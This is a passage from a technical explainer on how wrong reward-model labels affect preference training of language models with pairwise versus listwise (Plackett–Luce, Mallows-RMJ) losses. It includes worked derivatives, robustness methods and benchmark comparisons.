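D outscores A only 0.13% of the time. The last case requires two independent reversals, each across a gap of two points, so its probability is 0.023², or 0.05%. The label is therefore wrong at most about 0.2% of the time.

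Longer lists widen the gap between pair accuracy and full-ranking accuracy, especially if the extra responses fall within the same range of quality. With seven responses spaced evenly between 0 and 3, neighbours are only half a point apart. Average pair accuracy falls modestly, to 86%, but the full ranking is correct at most 11% of the time. Tang and Feng suspect for a similar reason that longer rankings need better data: the best few responses are relatively easy to pick out, but the rest may be hard to order.

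*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a study of methods that learn a decision maker's values from rankings, measured this crowding. When sessions grew from three alternatives to five, the average distance between the alternatives' true values fell from 0.120 to 0.090, which made reversals more likely. Larger sessions still generally gave better results, and one quality measure rose from 0.189 to 0.233 for one method. The measure of whether the true best alternative came first suffered most, since a single reversal can move that alternative out of first place.

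### How far one mistake moves the policy

To find the effect of a mistake, differentiate the Plackett–Luce loss with respect to the implicit score of the response in place $m$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{PL}}}{\partial g_{(m)}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{g_{(m)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{g_{(j)}}} \;-\; 1.$$

The sum adds the probabilities that the policy assigns to this response in each choice where it was available, and the −1 is for the choice it won. Training raises the response's score if the derivative is negative and lowers it if the derivative is positive.

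When training starts from the reference policy, all implicit scores are equal, so each choice is uniform. For four responses the derivatives are:

| Place | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 − 1 | −0.75 |
| Second | 1/4 + 1/3 − 1 | −0.42 |
| Third | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 − 1 | +0.08 |
| Last | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 − 1 | +1.08 |

The last response has the largest derivative because it loses every choice. If a mistake swaps two neighbours, their derivatives also swap, so each changes by the difference between their two rows. For comparison, a DPO pair starts with derivatives of −0.5 and +0.5, and flipping its label changes each by 1.0.

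The next table also gives the overlap between the wrong update and the correct one, which is the cosine of the angle between them. An overlap of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

| Mistake | Change in derivative | Overlap with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| First and second swapped | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Second and third swapped | 0.50 | 0.87 |
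| Third and last swapped | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Last moved to first | 1.83 for the moved response | −0.23 |
| DPO pair flipped | 1.00 | −1 |

Swapping the top two responses in a full ranking does little harm because the true best response, wrongly placed second, is still chosen next from the remaining three, which restores most of what its derivative lost. A label that records only the best of the four has no second choice, so the same mistake changes both responses' derivatives by 1.0, three times as much as in the full ranking.

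Swapping the bottom two responses changes the derivatives as much as flipping a pair does, because the last choice in a ranking is between two responses. The update as a whole still points more towards the correct update than away from it, because the top two responses are still pushed in the right direction. Only moving the last response to first place makes the update point away from the correct one.

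Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ranking error. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbours with the closest scores, and a top-rank error puts a lower-ranked response first. They consider top-rank errors more severe because they corrupt the early choices, which dominate the likelihood. With four responses at equal scores, the first choice contributes most to the loss, at $\log 4 = 1.39$, compared with 1.10 for the second and 0.69 for the third. But swapping the first two responses changes the update less than any other swap. Most of the harm from a top-rank error comes from how far the response moves, because it ends up above every response that should beat it.

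### How the effect changes during training

Once the policy gives the responses different scores, the position of a swap matters less. Suppose that the neighbours have implicit scores $a$ and $b$, and let $R$ be the sum of $e^g$ over all the responses ranked below them. Swapping the two changes their derivatives by

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+R} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+R}.$$

Swapping the last two responses always changes both of their derivatives by exactly 1, because $R$ is zero. Higher up the list, the changes start smaller and grow as the two responses' scores rise relative to those below. If the policy has learned implicit scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping the first two responses changes their derivatives by 0.84 and 0.67, up from 0.33 each at the start of training. Swapping the middle two changes theirs by 0.88 and 0.73. Flipping a DPO pair changes each derivative by 1, whatever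 the margin.

Moving the last response to first place now changes its derivative by 1.36, down from 1.83, but the wrong ranking has more influence relative to a correct one than before. With these scores, a correct ranking produces an update of length 0.54, because it is mostly consistent with the policy, while the wrong ranking produces one of length 1.13. DPO has the same weakness, since it also gives the most weight to labels that contradict the policy.

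The figures for equal scores therefore underestimate how much wrong rankings, especially mistakes near the top, affect a policy that has already learned the right order.

### How much of the signal survives

In the example with four responses, the reward model reverses an average of 0.52 of the six pairs in each list. These reversals all occur in the 44% of rankings that are wrong, so a wrong ranking has 1.18 reversed pairs on average. For the average to be this low, at least 82% of the wrong rankings must have only one reversed pair, which means two neighbouring responses are swapped. Such a ranking has the other five pairs in the right order and a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the true ranking.

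The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of how much training signal is lost. A better measure is the first update, averaged over all the labels that the noisy scores can produce. The last column below gives the component of this average along the correct update, as a percentage of the correct update's length.

| Training label | Chance of containing a mistake | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
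| Highest- and lowest-scored pair | at most 0.2% | 83% |
| One random pair | 8.7% | 89% |
| Best of four only | 17% | 78% |
| Top two in order, the rest unsorted | 32% | 85% |
| Full ranking | 44% | 87% |
| All six pairs | 44% | 89% |

The full ranking is wrong more than twice as often as the best-of-four label but keeps a larger share of its signal, almost as large as the share the six separate pairs keep. On this measure, a listwise loss is hardly more sensitive to independent Gaussian errors than a loss that breaks the same ranking into pairs.

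The figure for the highest- and lowest-scored pair is low because the reward model gives A the highest score only 83% of the time. When it doesn't, it usually scores B highest, and the pair loses signal because its label is "B over D" instead. That label is still correct, and the pair almost never produces a wrong one.

This extreme pair also leaves out the middle of the ranking. When the scores are correct, the pair is always A over D, so it provides no direct evidence about whether A is better than B or where C belongs. That matters if the policy already avoids answers as bad as D and must learn to choose between good ones. Tang and Feng add that keeping only this pair can distort the original preferences.

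### What a ranking adds when the model is right

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to learn a reward function from rankings of $K$ responses. The first maximizes the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. The second splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate Bradley–Terry comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The analysis assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

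Both methods converge on the true reward. For the split version, Zhu and colleagues prove that with $n$ rankings and $d$ features the estimation error is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible rewards become larger. The corresponding limit for the full likelihood contains an extra factor of $K^2$, which would make long rankings look worse. Zhu and colleagues think that this factor comes from a loose proof.

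With large samples, however, the full likelihood is more efficient than splitting rankings into pairs, meaning its estimates vary less from one dataset to another. Splitting loses efficiency because it counts A over C as a separate observation even when the ranking already puts A over B and B over C.

When all the true rewards are equal, splitting rankings of four responses into pairs gives estimates with about 6% more variance than using the full likelihood. For rankings of nine, the figure is 14%. Zhu and colleagues saw the same trend in a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and the gap was larger for nine responses than for four.

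Replacing a ranking with a single pair loses far more information. When the responses have equal rewards, one ranking of four responses contains as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons of random pairs. The reward model has to score four responses for a ranking instead of two for a pair, but the ranking still provides almost twice as much information per response scored.

These gains are in the accuracy of the estimated rewards, and more accurate estimates don't necessarily produce a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses and study the policy that always picks the one with the highest estimated reward. On average, this policy's reward is at least 0.1 below the best policy's, however many comparisons it learns from. One of the responses rarely appears in the data, so its estimated reward is unreliable and sometimes wrongly comes out highest. Lowering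 the estimates for responses with little data fixes this for both pairs and rankings.

The theory also assumes that judges disagree with the true order only as often as the Plackett–Luce model predicts, so it has no wrong labels in the usual sense. Rankings sorted by reward-model scores with Gaussian errors follow a different distribution. Both methods then fit a slightly wrong model, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the full likelihood is better.

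### A theorem about modelled probabilities

In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that Plackett–Luce models of three or more responses are in one sense more robust than the Bradley–Terry model. This appears to settle the question in favour of rankings, though the theorem concerns how strongly one predicted preference depends on others.

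In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ equal the odds that $i$ beats a third response $k$ multiplied by the odds that $k$ beats $j$. Suppose $i$ beats $k$ with probability 0.99 and $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.02. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, and their product is 2.02, so $i$ beats $j$ with probability 0.67. If training moves the first probability from 0.99 to 0.9801, the prediction for $i$ against $j$ drops to 0.50. If it moves to 0.9999, the prediction rises to 0.995 by the paper's formula, although the paper reports 0.96. A change of about one percentage point in a near-certain preference can change another prediction by 17 points or more.

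Xu and Kankanhalli call a probability $M$-sensitive to another where a small change in the second changes the first more than $M$ times as much. They then measure the area of the region where this happens, with both input probabilities running from 0 to 1. For the Bradley–Terry model the area is

$$\frac12 \ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt M}\ln\frac{\sqrt M+1}{\sqrt M-1},$$

and for a ranking of $K > 2$ responses it is

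$$\frac{\beta_s^2}{6\,\alpha_s M^2}, \qquad \alpha_s > 1,\; 0 < \beta_s < 1.$$

The constants $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ depend on the gaps between the responses' scores. According to the theorem, the sensitive region has a smaller area for rankings than for Bradley–Terry pairs for every $M$ above 1. At $M = 2$, the area is 0.074 for Bradley–Terry and below 0.042 for a ranking. Adding responses to a ranking raises $\alpha_s$ and lowers $\beta_s$, which shrinks the region further. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings may improve robustness, though they cost more to collect.

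The theorem covers how probabilities change inside a fitted model, but not what happens when a training label is wrong. If 20% of pairwise labels flip at random, no fitted probability in a large dataset goes above 0.8 or below 0.2. Within that range, a small change in one Bradley–Terry probability changes another by at most 1.6 times as much. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, the factor is 22. Label noise would therefore make the model less sensitive in this sense while making its predictions worse.

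The comparison between the two models is also uneven because the theorem concerns the probability that one response beats another for pairs, but the probability of one complete order for rankings. Individual orders are unlikely, so their probabilities have little room to change. With four equally good responses, for example, each of the 24 possible orders has a probability of about 4%. In the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A ranks above B depends only on the difference between their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Two reward models with the same scores therefore make the same pairwise predictions with the same sensitivity, even if one learned from rankings and the other from pairs.

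Xu and Kankanhalli's experiments test only pairwise training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share preferring the second to the third varied from 0 to 100% across datasets, and no examples compared the first with the third. The model's preference between the first and third swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some swings occurred outside the regions the theory predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may explain these.

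### Which assumptions decide the question

Rankings are clearly more sensitive than pairs if sensitivity means the chance that a label contains any mistake. They are also more sensitive than the extreme pair when errors are small and independent, because that pair is almost never wrong. If sensitivity means the loss of training signal, the same errors affect a full ranking about as much as they affect the pairs drawn from it, and the efficiency results favour rankings because each one contains more information. Xu and Kankanhalli's theorem doesn't support either side of the comparison.

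The result for the extreme pair depends heavily on the errors being small. Suppose instead that every score is correct except one, which is high enough to put its response first. If the overrated response is equally likely to be any of the four, the ranking is wrong 75% of the time and a random pair 25% of the time. The extreme pair is also wrong 25% of the time, because its higher-scored response is always the overrated one. In a list of $K$ responses, both kinds of pair are wrong with probability $1/K$. Heavy-tailed errors, like those Afsharrad and colleagues found on RewardBench, would therefore remove much of the extreme pair's advantage.

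The direction of a large error matters too. The table gives the signal kept at the start of training if every list contains one response scored far too high or far too low.

| Training label | One response overrated | One response underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Highest- and lowest-scored pair | 38% | 38% |
| All six pairs | 50% | 50% |
| Best of four only | 0% | 67% |
| Full ranking | 61% | 33% |

Training on a full ranking does less harm than training on the six pairs when a response is overrated, but more harm when one is underrated. The Plackett–Luce loss sharply lowers the score of a good response wrongly ranked last, while it raises the score of a response wrongly ranked first more moderately. A reward model that occasionally gives a good answer a very low score, for example because it mishandles unusual formatting, could therefore do more harm through rankings than through pairs.

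All these percentages are averages over many lists, so they also assume that the policy sees enough data for independent errors to cancel out. Collecting more rankings can help. In a door-closing task in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, collecting five rankings per round of feedback instead of one raised the average success rate from 25% to 62% over three runs. The paper attributes the gain to broader coverage of the task as well as the smaller influence of each noisy judgment. If the policy memorizes individual labels, the errors no longer cancel out. In the four-response example, a policy that memorized every training ranking would order 8.7% of pairs wrongly, as would one that memorized the labels for all six pairs. A policy that memorized only the extreme pairs would learn almost no wrong orderings, but it would learn nothing about the responses in between.

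A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not cancel out in rankings or pairs. A ranking repeats the bias wherever a longer answer moves up. A pair made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is also biased, because in a group of similar answers the longest is likely to score highest and the shortest lowest.

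## How can training on rankings be made to tolerate wrong labels?

Developers can make a ranking loss more tolerant of wrong labels by limiting how confident the policy becomes, limiting the influence of any one comparison, or correcting the loss for a known error rate. They can also change the labels, by keeping the reward model's scores instead of only their order or by leaving out the parts of a ranking that are most likely to be wrong. These methods reduce the harm from random errors, but none removes a consistent bias, and some make its effects worse.

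### Robust Plackett–Luce

Wu and colleagues assume that any observed ranking $\mu^*$ may be wrong, and they propose a robust loss that trains the policy for the worst alternative. Let $P$ be any probability distribution over the $K!$ possible rankings. The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The observed label puts all its probability on $\mu^*$. Moving to $P$ takes probability $1-P(\mu^*)$ away from that ranking and adds the same amount to the others, so the distance is $1-P(\mu^*)$.

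A total-variation ball of radius $\rho$ around the label therefore contains every distribution that gives the observed ranking a probability of at least $1-\rho$. The robust loss is the highest average Plackett–Luce loss that any distribution in this ball can produce. An adversary who wanted to raise the average as far as possible would move the whole allowance $\rho$ to the single ranking with the highest loss, which gives an exact formula:

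$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\mu^*) + \rho\,\max_{\mu}\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\mu).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest loss is the one that sorts the policy's implicit scores in ascending order, so it can be found without searching all 3.6 million possible rankings of ten responses. If two neighbours in a ranking have scores $a > b$, with the higher one first, swapping them changes only one term of the loss, from $\log(e^b+R)$ to $\log(e^a+R)$, where $R$ is the sum of $e^g$ over the scores $g of the responses below them. The new term is larger, so each such swap raises the loss, and repeated swaps end at the ascending order.

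Suppose the policy gives responses A, B and C implicit scores of 2, 1 and 0. The six possible rankings have these losses:

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce loss |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.721 |
| B, A, C | 1.535 |
| A, C, B | 1.721 |
| C, A, B | 2.721 |
| B, C, A | 3.535 |
| C, B, A | 3.721 |

If the observed ranking is A, B, C and $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is 0.9 × 0.721 + 0.1 × 3.721 = 1.021. The ordinary loss has derivatives of −0.335, −0.024 and +0.359 with respect to the three scores, so training would raise A and lower C. The robust loss has derivatives of −0.162, −0.070 and +0.232, so it moves the policy in a similar direction but raises A about half as fast.

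The difference grows if the policy keeps training on this one ranking. The ordinary loss pushes the scores apart forever, but under the robust loss they stop moving once A leads B by about 1.6 points and B leads C by about 2.3.

### A penalty on confidence

The worst ranking depends only on the policy's scores, so the extra term penalizes confident scores equally whether the observed ranking is correct or wrong.

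With two responses, if the policy agrees with the label, the worst ranking is the flipped label, and the robust loss is exactly the label-smoothing loss cDPO with $\varepsilon = \rho$. If the policy disagrees, the observed label is already the worst ranking, and the robust loss equals the ordinary DPO loss. A wrong label therefore keeps its full weight when the policy disagrees with it, while correct labels that the policy agrees with lose some weight.

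Like label smoothing, the robust loss adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause. If a share $\tilde p$ of labels favours one response, the fitted preference is $(1-\rho)\tilde p$ as long as this is above one half. In the earlier example, 20% flips turned a true preference of 0.9 into 0.74, and a radius of $\rho = 0.05$ lowers it to 0.703. With the same radius, if the labels are split more evenly than about 53 to 47, the fitted preference is exactly one half. This is sensible because labels for near ties carry little information.

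The method needs no model of how errors arise, but it guards against unusually bad errors. Its worst case reverses the policy's whole order, whereas most wrong rankings from a reward model swap two neighbours. The radius therefore has to be tuned rather than set to the estimated error rate, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. With near-tie errors in 40% of training rankings, a radius of 0.05 did slightly better than none for Qwen3-0.6B, while a radius of 0.5 cut Kendall's tau from 0.27 to 0.10.

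Other distributionally robust methods instead protect against a shift in the distribution of prompts or pairs, by giving more weight to examples with a high loss. Wrongly labeled examples often have a high loss, so this weighting can amplify their effect. Wu and colleagues tested two such pairwise methods on the same near-tie errors. With TV-DR-DPO, Kendall's tau fell from 0.270 at a radius of 0.1 to 0.119 at 0.8. With KLDPO, it fell from 0.267 to 0.206 when a lower temperature concentrated training on the high-loss pairs.

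### Why the constants grow with the length of the list

The theory behind robust Plackett–Luce contains constants that rise steeply with $K$, but this is not necessarily evidence that long rankings are fragile. The analysis assumes that the policy's log probabilities are linear in fixed features of length at most $B_\psi$, up to a normalizing term, and that the policy's parameters stay within a distance $D$ of the reference policy's. For any ranking, the loss is then at most $K(\log K + 2DB_\psi)$ and its gradient at most $2KB_\psi$. Both limits come from bounding each of the $K$ choices separately and adding the results.

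For a fixed dataset, the robust loss is convex, and training gets within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss, apart from sampling noise, after $O(K^2/\epsilon^2)$ steps. The online version is harder because the current policy generates the lists, which adds a term to the gradient, the robust loss multiplied by the gradient of the log probability of generating the list. Training can therefore lower the loss either by ranking a list better or by making lists with a high loss less likely.

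The limit on the additional term grows roughly as $K^2$, so its square grows as $K^4$. The curvature constant contributes another $K^2$. The number of online steps in the guarantee then grows as

$$\frac{K^6 B_\psi^4(\log K + DB_\psi)^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to lists of four multiplies $K^6$ by 64.

These are upper bounds on optimization time, and actual training may be much faster. They contain neither the noise rate nor $\rho$ and would be just as large for the ordinary loss with no wrong labels, so they are no evidence about sensitivity to wrong labels. The theory also doesn't guarantee a good policy. For a fixed dataset, it covers how close training gets to the lowest robust loss. For online training, it guarantees only that training finds a point where a smoothed version of the loss is nearly flat.

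### Mallows-RMJ

The Plackett–Luce loss depends on the gaps between scores. Tang and Feng also derive losses from Mallows-RMJ, a model in which only rank positions matter. Mallows models start from a central ranking and make other rankings exponentially less likely the further they are from it. Mallows-RMJ measures this distance with the reverse major index (RMJ), which adds $K-i$ whenever the responses in places $i$ and $i+1$ are in the wrong order, so a mistake near the top counts for more.

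This measure gives a simple formula for picking the best response from a list. If $d$ responses in the list rank above $y$ in the central ranking, a judge picks $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\cdots+\phi^{K-1}},$$

where $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the dispersion. With $\phi = 0.5$ and three responses, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%, whatever the rewards. Under Plackett–Luce, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%, while rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 37%, 33% and 30%.

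For two responses, the judge picks the worse one with probability $\phi/(1+\phi)$, or 20% when $\phi = 0.25$. This is the same as the constant flip rate, except that it can vary between prompts. This assumption describes a reward model's mistakes poorly, but the loss derived from it can still handle wrong labels well.

Maximizing the likelihood of a single-best label $y_w$ amounts to counting the responses that the policy scores above $y_w$, then multiplying by $-\log\phi$. A count changes in steps and has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each step with a logistic curve:

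$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\neq w}\sigma\big(g(x,y_i)-g(x,y_w)\big).$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so one badly wrong comparison can add only a limited amount to the loss. The weight of a comparison in the gradient is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the label. This weight is largest when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as $m$ becomes large and positive or large and negative. The table compares it with the weights for DPO and for robust Plackett–Luce with two responses and $\rho = 0.1$, leaving out the factor $-\log\phi$.

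| Margin in favour of the label | DPO | Robust Plackett–Luce | Smoothed Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Once the policy favors the right order by a margin of four points, a wrong label has 56 times less weight under Mallows-RMJ than under DPO. The drawback is that correct labels also get almost no weight when the policy strongly favors the wrong order. All margins are zero at the start of training, so no label is discounted yet. A consistent bias in the labels can therefore shape the policy early, and the loss then discounts the correct labels that contradict it.

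### Why random labels cancel out

The smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss has another useful property. Since $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, the losses on a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs flip at random, the average loss on a pair, again without the factor $-\log\phi$, is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m).$$

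Flipped labels add a constant to the loss and shrink the rest of it, so the same policy minimizes the loss at any flip rate below one half, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. This also holds for rankings when a fraction of them are replaced by completely random orders, because those orders put either item in a pair first equally often.

The Plackett–Luce loss lacks this property. Its average over the six rankings in the earlier table is 2.33 when the scores are 2, 1 and 0, but only 1.79 when the scores are equal, so random rankings push the policy towards scoring all responses equally.

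The drawback is that the Mallows-RMJ loss no longer reflects how strong a preference is. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether 60% or 99% of labels favour a response, so a policy can become very confident about a near tie, though the vanishing gradient slows this down.

Tang and Feng argue that relying on order gives the model some protection against noise and misspecification, and say this may help explain its good results. They did not test this explanation by adding wrong labels in any of their experiments.

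### Top-k labels and dispersion

For top-k feedback, the Mallows-RMJ loss compares each ranked response with the next one and the last ranked response with all the unranked ones. For the top two of four responses, it is

$$-\log\phi(x)\,\big[3\,\sigma(g_2-g_1)+\sigma(g_3-g_2)+\sigma(g_4-g_2)\big].$$

When all scores are equal, the loss has derivatives proportional to −0.75 for the first response and +0.25 for each of the others, the same as for a label that names only the best response. The second response's score at first falls like the rest, because it loses to the first with a weight of three and wins only two comparisons, each with a weight of one. Once the first response leads by two points, its comparison with the second has less weight, and the second's score begins to rise.

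The same holds for lists of any length. At the start of training, the order of responses below first place has no effect on a Mallows-RMJ update, whether that order is right or wrong. Ranking the wrong response first does as much initial damage as choosing it would with a single-best label.

The factor $-\log\phi(x)$ gives more weight to prompts on which preferences are consistent. Nobody observes $\phi$, so Tang and Feng adapt a proxy that Haoxian Chen and colleagues had proposed for pairs. It uses the entropy of the language model's next-word predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words. For responses of similar length, the proxy is roughly

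$$-\log\phi(x) \approx -\log\frac{\text{average entropy per token}}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})}.$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an average entropy of 1 gives a weight of 2.5, and an average of 0.2 gives 4.1. A factual question whose answer has one natural wording would therefore count for more than a request for a poem.

The proxy measures the language model's uncertainty about wording, which may not match the reward model's uncertainty about quality. If the reward model is wrong about a prompt that the language model answers predictably, the weighting increases the mistake's effect on training.

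### Correcting the ranking loss for a known error rate

The unbiased loss for pairs, rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues say the approach also applies to reward-model training and other preference losses. Extending it to rankings requires a rule for which wrong ranking replaces the right one, because a ranking can be wrong in many ways and a pair in only one.

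The simplest rule replaces a fraction $\eta$ of rankings with orders drawn at random from all $K!$ possibilities. If $\bar\ell$ is the Plackett–Luce loss averaged over every order, the expected loss on an observed ranking is $(1-\eta)$ times the clean loss plus $\eta\bar\ell$. Solving for the clean loss gives the correction:

$$\hat\ell(\mu) = \frac{\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\mu)-\eta\,\bar\ell}{1-\eta}.$$

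For $K=2$, replacing a fraction $\eta$ of the rankings with random ones flips half of those replaced, so the formula becomes the rDPO loss with $\varepsilon = \eta/2$. Each denominator in the Plackett–Luce loss sums over the responses not yet ranked, and in a random order all sets of the same size are equally likely to remain. We can therefore compute $\bar\ell$ with one sum per nonempty set of responses, which for five responses means 31 sums instead of 120 rankings.

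With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta = 0.3$, the corrected loss is 0.033 for the order A, B, C and 4.32 for the reverse order. Subtracting $\bar\ell$ pushes the scores apart, which offsets the pull of random rankings towards equal scores. Robust Plackett–Luce instead pulls the scores even closer together.

Like rDPO, this correction increases the variance and does not prevent memorization. It also assumes that a complete reversal is as likely as a swap of two neighbours.

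A rule for near-tie errors would be more realistic. If the two closest neighbours swap with probability $\varepsilon$, only two rankings are involved, the observed $\mu$ and its swapped version $\mu'$, and the correction is

$$\hat\ell(\mu) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\mu)-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\mu')}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The developer has to know both $\varepsilon$ and which pair is likely to swap. A fully general correction needs the probability that each true ranking is recorded as each possible ranking, which for five responses is a table of 14,400 numbers. One ranking per prompt is not enough to estimate them all reliably.

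### Keeping the scores

A developer who has the reward model's scores can keep the size of each gap by turning it into a soft label, a target probability such as $q = \sigma\big((\hat r_1-\hat r_2)/T\big)$, where $T$ sets the scale. The loss becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and is lowest when the policy's predicted preference equals $q$. A near tie gets a target close to 0.5, so reversing it hardly matters. For a longer list, the targets can be the Plackett–Luce probabilities of each response coming first, computed from the scores.

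Soft labels make each update less erratic. If the true gap is one point, $T=1$, and errors give the score difference a standard deviation of 1, hard labels need about a third more pairs to be as reliable as soft labels. Reliability here is the ratio of the average first update to its random variation.

Hard labels can still do better when the reward model understates real differences. At $T=1$, a reward model trained on data with 30% random flips should give soft labels no higher than 0.70, even for a clearly better response. Soft labels would stop pushing the policy toward that response once its implied preference probability reached the label, while hard labels would keep pushing it in the right direction. Lowering $T$ raises this limit but also moves the labels for near ties back toward 0 or 1.

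Another option is to keep the hard label and multiply each pair's loss by its score gap. With the same true gap and errors, 16% of labels are wrong, but they tend to have small gaps, so they get only 7% of the total weight. The benefit disappears when the errors are biased. For the length-biased reward model described earlier, on pairs where the better answer is shorter, 69% of labels are wrong and weighting by the gap gives them 78% of the weight, because the bias widens the gap in favor of the longer answer.

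Weighting labels by their gap also magnifies large isolated errors, like those that Afsharrad and colleagues found on RewardBench. Each error gets far more influence than a correct label with a gap of one point, whereas sorting counts it once, like any other label.

A listwise loss can use the scores even more directly by fitting the policy's implicit scores to them:

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\big(g_i-\bar g\big)-\big(\hat r_i-\bar r\big)\Big]^2,$$

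where $\bar g$ and $\bar r$ are averages over the list. Random errors that average zero cancel out over many lists without shrinking the gaps, which sorted labels cannot guarantee. But if the reward model overrates one of four responses by 5 points, that response's target rises by 3.75 and the other three fall by 1.25 each. If the error recurs on similar responses, the policy learns it at full size.

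### Shorter rankings and safer pairs

Developers can also train on less of each ranking without changing the loss. Top-k truncation removes mistakes among the lower responses, and how much this helps depends on the errors. The table adds the top-two label to the earlier comparison of lists of four and gives the share of the training signal that remains at the start of Plackett–Luce training.

| Training label | Small Gaussian errors | One response overrated | One response underrated |
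|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four only | 78% | 0% | 67% |
| Top two in order | 85% | 47% | 57% |
| Full ranking | 87% | 61% | 33% |

Truncating the ranking loss to the top places reduces the harm when the reward model wrongly ranks a good response last, because the loss no longer separates last place from the other places below the cutoff. But truncation increases the harm when the reward model overrates a response, because fewer later choices remain to offset a wrong winner. Keeping the top two places is a reasonable compromise if both kinds of error occur.

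Tang and Feng note that their losses accept lists of different sizes, so a developer could sample more responses for some prompts than for others. Longer lists make most sense for prompts whose responses have well-separated scores.

Developers who train on pairs usually compare the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sampled responses, but sampling more responses gives the reward model more chances to make an extreme mistake. Suppose it gives one response in a hundred a score far above all the others, regardless of quality. The next table shows how often such a response would be the preferred one in the pair.

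| Responses sampled | Highest scorer is overrated | Second-highest scorer is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 13.5% |

Taking the second-highest scorer loses some quality when the scores are right. If true rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the best of five responses is on average 0.67 standard deviations better than the second best, and with 16 responses the gap falls to 0.48. Skipping the top scorer therefore loses less quality as the pool grows, and it also protects more against scoring errors. The same reasoning applies to the lowest scorer, which may be a good response that the reward model has misjudged.

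## What have experiments comparing pairs and rankings found?

Language models trained on rankings have usually done about as well as models trained on pairs, or better, but it is often unclear whether the rankings caused the improvement, because switching from pairs to rankings tends to change the training loss, the number of responses and the length of training as well. Most studies also use one source of labels and never vary how many are wrong, so they test rankings at a single, unknown level of noise. The main study that did vary the error rate found no general tendency for errors to harm training on rankings more than training on pairs.

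### Pairs against top-k rankings

Tang and Feng used their lists of five scored responses to compare DPO with several ranking losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. For DPO, they trained on the best and worst of the five responses. Each of the other losses used that same pair, the single best response, or a top-k ranking.

The trained models were tested on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini judged both benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard a second time. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long. The table shows win rates in percent.

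| Loss | Label | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, plain | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | Best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO | All pairs in the top-2 ranking | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | – |
| Multinomial logit | Best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Multinomial logit | Top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
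| Mallows-RMJ | Best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
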